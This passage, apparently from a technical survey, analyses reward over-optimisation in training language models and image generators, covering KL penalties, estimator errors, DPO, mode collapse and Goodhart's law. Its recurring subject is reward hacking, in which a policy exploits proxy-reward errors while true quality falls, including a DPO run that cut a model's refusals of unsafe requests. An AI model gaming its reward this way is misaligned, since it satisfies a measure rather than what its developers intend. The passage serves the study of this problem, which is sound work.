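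Early stopping and a KL penalty are no longer interchangeable either. With a penalty, training can still settle only at the tilted policy if every response keeps a positive probability. At $\beta = 0.25$ the exploit starts to spread after roughly 500 units of time instead of 14,000. The penalty keeps the ordinary response in use, so the good response never gets close to 100% and does not reduce the exploit's probability as far. Stopping at time 61 without a penalty would give a better policy than letting the penalised run finish.

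The times in the table are not predictions for a language model. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, and a response with a probability of 0.008% appears about once in 12,500 samples. A network also shares its parameters among responses, so a rare exploit can become more likely when training reinforces similar responses.

### Reward errors that slow training down or speed it up

Because ordinary policy gradient favours responses that are already common, the harm from a reward error depends on where the policy starts. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors on this basis. They replace the table with a policy in which each response has a list of features $\phi(y)$, and its logit is a weighted sum of those features. Under exact gradients with very small steps, the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

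$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(\hat r(z) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]\big)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets measure how much the features of $z$ and $y$ overlap. A response therefore gains from its own advantage and from the advantages of responses that resemble it.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response outscores the best one | Harmful, can cause reward hacking | Training goes far enough |
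| A bad response gets a middling score | Harmful, slows training | The base policy gives it more often than the best response |
| A wrong score is below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless | The response is not the best one |
| A wrong score is on a response that is rare under the base policy | Harmless | Training is short enough |
| A mediocre response gets a low score | Can be helpful, speeds up training | The base policy gives it more often than the best response |

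The result that reward errors on rare responses are harmless covers only a limited training time $T$, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that a one-in-10,000 error can dominate the tilted policy. Suppose the features have length at most 1, and the two rewards differ by at most $\Delta$ on a set of responses and agree elsewhere. Then training on either reward gives policies within $\varepsilon$ of each other in total variation distance if the set's base probability is at most $2\varepsilon/(\Delta e^{10T})$. For a base probability of 0.001, $\Delta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this guarantee holds only up to $T = 0.23$. The exploit in the table stays negligible for far longer than that, but it eventually dominates the policy.

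The central theorem concerns a base policy $\pi_0$ that gives a mediocre response much more often than the best response, $y_\star$. If training uses the true reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and stalls there. Shang and colleagues prove that the time needed to approach the best reward is then at least of order $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13}$. If training instead uses a proxy that gives the mediocre response the lowest score, the time is at most of order $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-1}$. The difference between the two times grows without limit as the best response becomes rarer.

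In a simulation, the true reward was 1 for the best response, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for all others. The policy stalled on the mediocre response under this reward, but moved directly to the best one when the mediocre reward was lowered to −1. Low initial variance did not cause the stall, since the true reward had higher initial variance than the altered one. That variance collapsed during training as the policy concentrated on one response.

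The detailed theorem assumes a rather special starting point, in which bad responses make up at most a tenth of the base policy's output and the best response at most slightly more than 1%, so the mediocre response starts with at least 88%. It also assumes that responses share no features. If the best and mediocre responses have opposing features, the delay gets longer and training may never reach the best response. If they are similar enough, training may need a middling reward for the mediocre response to reach the best one.

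A helpful error of this kind saves training time, but it cannot raise the true reward attainable at a given KL divergence, because tilting by the true reward already gives the maximum. The stall is harmful only when the policy would move to a better response after it. In the table above, the good response has the middle proxy reward and the exploit has the highest, so the stall delays the drop in true reward by thousands of units of time.

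#### Tests on language models

Researchers usually judge reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Shang and colleagues changed this measure so that a wrong ranking does not count if the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since training would not favour them. They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, and used a separate reward model in place of the true reward.

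The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable responses, which also follows from the theory, did not consistently help. The classification partly describes what happens in training, but it is a weak guide for choosing a reward model.

In a second experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was noticeably easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed,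 which is expected if the model almost never follows both instructions by chance.

### How far trained policies fall short

Most large-scale training uses refinements of the policy gradient method. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) limits how much each update can change the policy and usually trains a second network to predict the average score. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average.

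Monteiro Paes and colleagues used these two algorithms to train the policies that they found fell short of the limit on proxy reward. They used a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model for the safety task and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for the summaries. They did 56 training runs in all because both algorithms are sensitive to their settings. The table gives the largest gain in proxy reward within the range of KL divergences that their estimate of the limit covers.

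| | Safety | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

The best GRPO runs reached 77% and 73% of the maximum gain. PPO did about as well on safety but reached only 55% on summaries, and that figure comes from a run the researchers considered too noisy for their main comparison. They call the shortfall a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning. The evidence supports this for two small-to-medium models and the settings one group tried, but better-tuned runs might close part of the gap.

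A policy whose reward is only modestly below the limit can still be very far from the tilted policy. As shown earlier, a policy misses the maximum of the penalised objective by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$. Many of the safety runs used $\beta$ around 0.02. For that $\beta$, a policy 0.5 points below the limit at its own KL divergence would be at least 25 nats from the tilted policy, too far to reasonably be called an approximation of it.

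The limit on proxy reward still holds for these policies, since it applies to every policy, and so do the bounds on how much the true reward can change at a given KL divergence. The covariance condition does not apply to them, because it gives the slope of the true reward along the tilted curve, and these policies are not on that curve. Their true reward could be higher than the formula predicts, as in the three-response table, or lower, if the divergence comes from changes that do not improve the answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured only the proxy in this comparison, so their results do not show which happened.

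### The penalty on paper and in the code

Part of the mismatch can come from the KL penalty. Training can only estimate the KL divergence, using the responses it samples. The simplest estimate is $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, whose average over the policy's own responses equals the KL divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate that is correct on average can still produce a wrong gradient.

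If the programmer subtracts the penalty estimate from the reward, the average gradient is correct. If the programmer instead adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the estimate's average gradient is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = 0$, because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the penalty contributes only noise.

GRPO popularised a third version. It puts $\rho - 1 - \ln\rho$ into the loss, where $\rho = \pi_0/\pi$ for each token. This estimate also has the right average, but its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, at each token. For a response of a single token we can solve for the resulting optimum:

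$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\lambda - \hat r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant above the highest score that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reversed divergence charges heavily for abandoning common responses but very little for making a rare one common. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.25$, this optimum gives the exploit 86% of the time, compared with 32% for the tilted policy. Longer texts do not reduce to this formula, but they have the same mismatch between the stated objective and the gradient.

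Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. Putting the simple estimate into the loss made several runs unstable. The GRPO version trained stably but did worse than subtracting the simple estimate from the reward. With the correct gradient, Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$ was on average 6% more accurate, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19% more accurate on science questions outside the training material. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy, as expected when the reward is close to what the designers want.

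Many implementations also clip the logarithm to a range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, so that a few extreme samples do not destabilise training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, point out that clipping introduces an error that more data does not remove. Once a response is more than $e^\tau$ times as likely as under the base policy, its penalty stops growing. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.25$ and $\tau = 5$, a policy that always gives the exploit scores 0.75 on the clipped objective, while the tilted policy scores 0.62. Without clipping, the scores are 0.27 and 0.56.

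Some recent training methods drop the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) adds a correction to the reward instead and reports a peak gold reward of 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. These are peaks during training, so the final policy only reaches them if training stops at the right time. Without the penalty, the ideal update raises $t$ by the same amount at every step, and only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves.

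### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor samples from the policy during training. It starts from the formula for the tilted policy, solved for the reward: $\hat r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the tilted policy for some reward, and we can read that *implicit reward* off its probabilities. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, we can put the implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. The unknown $Z$ cancels, and the loss for this comparison is

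$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}.$$

If the policy is flexible enough and the data contain plenty of comparisons among all responses, minimising the DPO loss gives the same tilted policy that a reward model and perfect reinforcement learning would produce. DPO is therefore also sensitive to small $\beta$. If the data contain only one comparison between two responses, or several that all agree, no finite $m$ minimises the loss, and training keeps raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

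#### Where the probability goes

The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each comparison. Suppose the base policy gives the preferred response 30% of the time, the rejected one 30%, and responses that appear in no comparison 40%. A tuned policy with shares of 45%, 15% and 40% has the same loss as one with shares of 3%, 1% and 96%. In the second policy, the unseen responses have the highest implicit reward.

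Which of these policies training reaches depends on how each step affects responses other than the ones it trains on. If the policy is a table with a separate logit for each response, each step raises the logit of the preferred response $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected response $y_l$ by the same amount, leaving the others unchanged. Suppose the base policy gives $y_w$ 1% of the time, $y_l$ 50%, and responses outside the data 49%. After a shift of 2 in each logit, the shares are 12%, 11% and 78%. Most of the probability that $y_l$ lost has gone to responses outside the data because they were more common than $y_w$. If training continues, $y_w$ eventually gets most of the probability.

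In a neural network, training also changes the logits of unseen responses. With the feature-based policy of Shang and colleagues, a training step on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ changes the logit of any response $z$ in proportion to $\langle \phi(z),\, \phi(y_w) - \phi(y_l)\rangle$. If length is the only feature and the preferred answer has 200 words while the rejected one has 100, the logit of an unseen 1,000-word answer rises five times as much as that of the preferred answer. A learned reward model could extrapolate in the same way, but reinforcement learning samples the long answers and scores them, which gives developers a chance to notice. Standard DPO doesn't sample from its policy during training. Corrected preference losses are meant to penalize such large changes more heavily.

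Over-optimisation does occur with DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, much as it does when a policy trains against an explicit reward model. It often began to fall before the first pass through the dataset ended, so repeated passes over the same comparisons cannot fully explain the decline.

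Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Unintentional Unalignment*, that DPO can make the preferred response itself less likely, and that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

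## Image generators and the loss of variety

Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Write $x_N$ for the initial noise and $x_0$ for the finished image. At each step, a neural network takes the prompt and the current noisy picture and predicts a slightly cleaner one, and the sampler adds a little fresh Gaussian noise, so each step is a draw from a normal distribution. Together, the steps define a policy over finished images, much as a language model's token choices define a policy over texts. *Flow models* are closely related, and developers can tune them in the same way if the sampler adds noise at each step. The reward model scores only the finished image, so the objective is the same as for text, and its maximiser is again the base policy tilted by the proxy reward.

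### Learning from scores or from gradients

DDPO and DPOK are policy gradient methods that treat each denoising step as an action and make the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to flow models in the same way. These methods need only each image's score, so they work with any reward a computer can calculate, such as whether a text-recognition program can read the words on a sign in the image.

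DRaFT and AlignProp also use the slope of the reward. Once we fix the random noise, the finished image is a differentiable function of the network's parameters $\theta$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \hat r(x_0) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} \hat r(x_0).$$

Clark, Vicol and colleagues, in *Directly Finetuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, pass this gradient back through the entire sampler or, to save compute, through only its last few steps. They report better results than with reinforcement learning.

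The gradient of the proxy is $\nabla r + \nabla e$, so it also points towards the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model gives slightly higher scores to images with a faint pattern, so that moving any pixel value by $\delta$ in the pattern's direction adds $\epsilon\delta$ to the score. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If they all move by $\delta$ in random directions, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about $\sqrt{786{,}432}\,\epsilon\delta \approx 887\,\epsilon\delta$. The gradient gives the pattern's direction for every value, so moving each value by $\delta$ in that direction raises the score by $786{,}432\,\epsilon\delta$. A policy gradient method would have to infer the pattern from the scores of many images.

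A generator cannot set each pixel independently, so this calculation overstates what fine-tuning can do, but the danger is still real. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) found in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* that AlignProp usually produced unrecognisable images by the end of training, even with a KL penalty. They used earlier versions of those models in their comparisons.

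### The KL divergence of a chain of steps

Computing the probability of a finished image is expensive because many chains can end in the same image. Training therefore penalises the divergence between whole chains. If $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the tuned and base models' predictions and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the noise at step $k$, this divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{chain}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\lVert \mu(x_k) - \mu_0(x_k)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right].$$

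We can split the same quantity into a part for the finished image and a part for the route that led to it:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{chain}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x_0)\,\|\,\pi_0(x_0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x_{1:N} \mid x_0)\,\|\,\pi_0(x_{1:N} \mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the sum over the steps is at least the KL divergence between finished images. The two are equal only if the tuned model reaches each image by the same mix of routes as the base model. Suppose the base model is equally likely to take either of two routes at an early step, and the choice has no effect on the final image. A tuned model that takes one of them 90% of the time has a chain divergence of 0.37 nats, although its images have the same distribution as the base model's.

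A limit on the chain divergence therefore also limits how far the distribution of images can move, and the earlier bounds on the change in true reward still hold. But the penalised optimum can differ slightly from the tilted policy, because training leaves the distribution of the starting noise unchanged. The starting noise therefore acts like part of the prompt. Fine-tuning can shift probability among the images that one starting noise can lead to, but not from one starting noise to another. This restriction matters little if the noise added later mostly determines the image, and more if the sampler adds little noise.

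### Whether reverse KL causes over-optimisation

Researchers often blame over-optimisation in image generators on the direction of the KL divergence. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, attribute over-optimisation to the "mode-seeking" behaviour of reverse KL and to brittle reward gradients. Kim and colleagues attribute AlignProp's failure under a penalty to this mode-seeking behaviour, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses it to explain the loss of variety in language models trained to reason.

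As shown earlier, maximising the objective is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$, the divergence from the policy to its target, the tilted policy. This divergence is called *reverse KL*, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi)$ is called *forward KL*. A *mode* is a peak of a distribution, such as a cluster of similar images. Reverse KL increases a lot when the policy gives outputs that the target rarely gives, but only a little when the policy leaves out some of the target's modes.

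Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals the target $\pi_t$ and positive otherwise. If the model can represent $\pi_t$ and training reaches it, both directions give the same final policy, with exactly as much variety as $\pi_t$. Any exploit that the reward error has made common in $\pi_t$ is just as common in a policy fitted by forward KL.

When the model cannot match the target, mode-seeking can either help or harm, so it is not a general explanation of over-optimisation. If the policy in the earlier example, with an ordinary response, a good one and an exploit, must always give the same response, minimising reverse KL leads it to give the one with the highest probability under $\pi_t$. At $t = 4$ this is the good response, and the true reward is 1, compared with 0.26 for the tilted policy. At $t = 5$ it is the exploit, and the true reward is −1, compared with −0.19.

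### Three ways to lose variety

#### The optimum has little variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the tilted policy is itself varied. They start from the ratio between two outputs' probabilities, which tilting multiplies by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the outputs' rewards. A gap of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.01$ multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, the same gap multiplies it by more than $10^{43}$.

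Variety falls even if the reward has no errors. Suppose the base policy generates 1,000 images with equal probability, each image's proxy reward equals its true reward, and the rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. We can measure a policy's variety by the number of equally likely images that would have the same entropy. For the tilted policy, this number is about 270 at $\beta = 0.1$, 27 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 3 at $\beta = 0.001$, while the average true reward rises towards 1.

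Two outputs with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio at every $\beta$. If a base model produces a photograph of a dog 15 times as often as a painting of one, and both score 1, the tilted policy also produces the photograph 15 times as often. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. But the objective has not removed any variety among the good outputs here, since their ratio is the same as in the base model.

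When two outputs differ in both reward and base probability, $\beta$ determines which is more common. In one of their examples, a common output has a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, while a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a base log-probability of −5.95. The output with the higher reward becomes the more common of the two once $\beta$ falls below $0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that collapse cannot occur, because the optimum gives a positive probability to every output that the base policy can give. The mathematics is right, but a probability can be positive and still so small, such as one in $10^{43}$, that no user would ever see the output.

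Reversing the penalty to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ does not solve the problem. As we saw with GRPO, the target is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)/(\lambda - \hat r(y))$. Two outputs with equal rewards still keep the probability ratio they had under $\pi_0$, and a small $\beta$ still concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring outputs.

#### The model cannot represent the optimum

In the textbook account of mode-seeking, the model is too simple to match its target. For example, the target might be an equal mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −4 and 4, while the model is a single bell curve.

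| Single bell curve | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches one of the two | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Has the target's mean and variance | 2.10 | 0.72 |

When a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak and miss the other, while minimizing forward KL tends to spread it over both peaks and the empty region between them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this difference disappears when they replace the bell curve with a table of adjustable probabilities, which can match both peaks.

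Even large networks have limited flexibility. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers language models with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest. The ideal policy produces all valid outputs in the base model's proportions. This requires the network to coordinate its choices at every point where texts diverge, which is much harder than repeating one valid text. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that a small $\beta$ leads to collapse when the network's flexibility is limited in this way.

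For example, suppose the network can represent only two useful policies. One is varied, gives valid outputs 95% of the time and is 1 nat from the base policy. The other always repeats a valid text that the base policy gives once in a million tries, so it is 13.8 nats away. The objectives are $0.95 - \beta$ and $1 - 13.8\beta$, so the repetitive policy scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.004. If half of the base policy's outputs are valid, the ideal policy would score $1 - 0.69\beta$, which is higher than both.

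#### Training has not reached the optimum

Policy gradient training can also lose variety on the way to the optimum. Suppose the base policy produces two equally good images 30% and 10% of the time and bad images 60% of the time. Good images earn a reward of 1 and bad ones 0. Ordinary policy gradient reinforces common outputs more strongly, so the more common good image gains faster. With exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty, the two good images have shares of about 95% and 4% by the time 99% of outputs are good. The tilted policy with the same average reward produces them 74% and 25% of the time. Further training without a penalty widens the gap, whereas training with one would eventually restore the original three-to-one ratio.

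The three causes need different remedies. If the optimum itself lacks variety, a better training algorithm or a larger network will not restore it. Fitting by forward KL, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* approximates using groups of sampled answers, may help if the network or the training causes the loss of variety, but it does not change the target.

#### Variety and true reward

A policy can lose variety without losing true reward, because the true reward scores one output at a time. Its average is the same whether the policy produces a thousand equally good images or repeats one of them. In the example with 1,000 images, variety nearly disappeared while the average true reward rose. True reward can also fall without a loss of variety. If the reward model overrates strong colours, the tuned model may draw as many subjects and layouts as before but make them all garish.

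Designers usually want variety, but the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so it cannot account for variety. Designers have to measure variety separately.

### Toy distributions with a known target

Low-dimensional problems make it possible to compare a tuned model directly with its target. Kim and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points in the plane that formed several separate clusters. They then tried to sample from the tilted distribution for two rewards:

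$$r(X,Y) = -\frac{X^2}{100} - Y^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(X,Y) = -X^2 - \frac{(Y-1)^2}{10}.$$

The first reward subtracts 0.25 for a point five units to the side of the origin and 25 for one five units above it. The target therefore keeps several clusters along the horizontal axis and almost none far above or below it. The second reward favours a vertical band instead.

Policy gradient training and backpropagation both reached high rewards but missed some of the target's clusters. *Approximate guidance*, which leaves the model unchanged and pushes each denoising step towards a higher predicted reward, produced points with low rewards. Kim and colleagues' method, DAS, found all the clusters, and its samples were the closest to the target by earth mover's distance, the average distance points must move to turn one sample into the other. DAS again came closest on a three-dimensional spiral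 sheet with a reward that strongly favoured points near the plane $Z = 0$.

DAS needs no fine-tuning. It denoises several candidates in parallel, predicts a finished image from each noisy one, and scores these predictions with the reward. It then copies promising candidates and drops poor ones, taking into account how plausible each step is under the base model. Early predictions are unreliable, so the reward's influence starts near zero and grows as the picture becomes clearer. Under some conditions on the reward and the sampler, averages over the candidates converge to averages under the tilted policy as the number of candidates grows.

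Kim and colleagues attribute the missing clusters to reverse KL, but an experiment in their appendix points to a different cause. They trained networks on the same kind of target with the same type of objective, but varied whether the network started from the pre-trained model or from random parameters, and whether its design included the slope of the target distribution. Only the network that started from random parameters and used the slope found all the clusters. A network of the same design that started from the pre-trained model missed some. Both runs used reverse KL, so it cannot explain the difference on its own. The effect of the starting point suggests that training got stuck before reaching the optimum. These networks had two layers of 64 units, and large image models may behave differently.

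The toy problems do not test over-optimisation, because their rewards have no errors and the tilted distribution is by definition the right answer. When the reward is imperfect, whether the method avoids over-optimisation, as claimed in the title, depends on the choice of $\beta$ as well as on the sampler.

With real images, accurate sampling did help. Kim and colleagues ran a test that allowed each method only 1,024 queries to an aesthetic score. SEIKO, which fine-tunes by backpropagation with a KL penalty, averaged 6.88, and DAS averaged 6.77. On ImageReward, a model of human preferences that neither method optimised, SEIKO scored −0.31 and DAS 1.25. The images from DAS were also more varied. Methods with nearly equal proxy rewards can therefore differ widely on another measure. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sampler, because SEIKO also penalises movement away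 from its previous round and so has a somewhat different target.

### Proxy and held-out scores in image models

He, Ye and colleagues (*GARDO*, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards computed by software. One measures whether a program can read the text in the image. The other, GenEval, checks whether the image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. As a proxy for true quality, the researchers used HPSv3, a learned model of human preferences that was not used in training. They measured variety by how much the features of images in a group differed.

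| Reward | Training | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None (base model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text | No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text | β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | None (base model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval | No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval | β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

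Without a penalty, the proxy scores rose sharply while HPSv3 and variety fell, and the images had blurred backgrounds and visible noise. With $\beta = 0.01$, the proxy scores rose less, but HPSv3 ended above the base model's level. These results are consistent with a true reward that rises and then falls, but the scores come from the end of training and do not show the whole curve.

Part of the damage may come from how GRPO normally divides each image's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. If those scores typically differ by only 0.01, the division enlarges the differences a hundredfold, which has much the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 100. The penalised runs in the table omit this step, but omitting it without a penalty raised HPSv3 only to 8.32 and 6.91, so the penalty accounts for most of the improvement.

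GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose proxy score looks suspiciously high compared with two other reward models. It also gives more weight to good images that are unlike the rest of their group, and periodically replaces the base policy in the penalty with the current policy, which weakens the penalty over time. If the penalty applied to every image and each round between replacements reached its optimum, four rounds at $\beta = 0.04$ would produce the same tilted policy as one round at $\beta = 0.01$.

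On GenEval, GARDO ended with more variety than the base model but a lower HPSv3 score, so restoring variety did not fully restore quality. When He and colleagues extended the text run from 600 to 1,400 steps, the proxy score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, below the base model's score. GARDO therefore seems only to have delayed over-optimisation.

A strong penalty also limits improvement when the reward is accurate. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained models to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time, the model trained by GRPO with $\beta = 0.04$ succeeded 9% of the time, and the one trained by GRPO without a penalty succeeded 28% of the time.

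#### Different ceilings for different prompts

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked several scores while optimising only CLIP, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt. They did not train on the other match score, ICT, or on the two models of human preference, HPS and HP. The second column gives each model's accuracy in predicting which image people prefer.

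| Score | Accuracy | Change after 200 steps | After 300 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (optimised) | 60.3% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The first 200 steps raised the CLIP score by 3.4% with almost no loss on the other scores. The last 100 steps added less than a percentage point on CLIP, while HP lost more than three. Of the two most accurate models' scores, ICT rose and HP fell, so a researcher who had checked only ICT would have seen no over-optimisation.

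Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to differences between prompts in the highest score an image can reach. They estimated these ceilings from 50 images for each of 20 prompts. They argue that existing methods push the scores for all prompts towards a single constant $C$ by minimising $C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$, where the $R_k$ are the rewards and the $w_k$ their weights. But $C$ disappears when we take the gradient of this loss, so its value cannot affect training. It would matter if the loss were, for example, the squared difference between $C$ and the weighted sum.

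Because prompts have different ceilings, a single $\beta$ or stopping time may also allow too much optimization on some prompts while others are still improving. When the images for a prompt are already nearly as good as they can be, their true reward varies little, and most of the variation in their scores is error. By the covariance condition, even a modest tendency to overrate the worse images is then enough to lower the true reward.

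Average scores can hide this, so Ba and colleagues also count the images that beat the baseline on every score at once. With their own method, which gives each prompt its own targets, 48% of images did so when there were two scores, but only 17% when there were four.

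## Toy examples and controlled experiments that check the predicted trends

The account so far makes four predictions that experiments can check. As optimisation gets stronger, the proxy reward keeps rising. The true reward rises at first, then peaks and falls if the proxy overrates enough bad responses near the top of its scale. With a more accurate reward model, this peak occurs at stronger optimisation. Close to the base policy, gains in reward grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

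To check these predictions, experimenters need a true reward they can compute. In a small decision problem, they can write one down. In experiments on language models, they usually use a gold reward model.

### Random decision problems

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated small environments with up to 512 states. Some were grids that an agent walks across, sometimes beside a cliff. Others were trees, or sets of states with random transitions. For each environment, they drew two random rewards, used the first as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to get ten proxies, ranging from nearly identical to the true reward to almost unrelated to it.

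They then computed the policy for each proxy at 27 levels of optimisation, using a planning algorithm instead of training. In one version, the agent earns a bonus for the entropy of its action choices. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty, because the KL divergence from a policy that picks uniformly at random among $A$ actions is $\ln A$ minus the entropy. The size of the bonus therefore plays the role of $\beta$. A second way of varying the optimisation gave similar results.

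The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This includes even slight falls, and small falls were far more common than large ones. The percentage also depends on the mix of proxies, because a proxy that barely differs from the true reward seldom causes a fall. We therefore cannot apply the percentage to language models.

Karwowski and colleagues treated each reward as a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, and measured the distance between two rewards as the angle between their lists. In further runs on random problems, more distant proxies tended to have larger falls (correlation 0.29) and earlier peaks (correlation −0.34 between distance and the position of the peak). Both trends are in the predicted direction, but distance explains only about a tenth of the variation in either. The number of states made no clear difference.

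### Why the true reward turns

As we saw with hackable proxies, an agent's expected total reward is linear in its visit counts. In symbols, the counts are

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, P(s_k = s,\, a_k = a \mid \pi),$$

where $k$ numbers the steps and $\gamma < 1$ gives later steps less weight. The achievable counts form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random.

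Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true reward geometrically. From a point inside the polytope, the proxy rises fastest along a straight line, and the true reward also rises along that line if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually the line meets a face of the polytope. The policy cannot cross the face, because probabilities cannot be negative, so it continues along the face. The true reward may fall in this new direction.

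Suppose an agent decides independently whether to take each of two options, taking the first with probability $x$ and the second with probability $y$. The proxy reward is $2x + y$ and the true reward is $x - y/2$, so the angle between their coefficient vectors is about 53 degrees.

| | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| The path meets the boundary | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.625 |
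| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

The tilted policy for the same proxy also curves towards that corner but never touches the boundary. Its true reward peaks at 0.54 near $t = 1.7$ and then falls towards 0.5. The covariance condition also explains this fall. By the peak, the agent almost always takes the first option, so that choice has little variance left, while the second choice still varies and moves the two rewards in opposite directions.

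#### A stopping rule and its price

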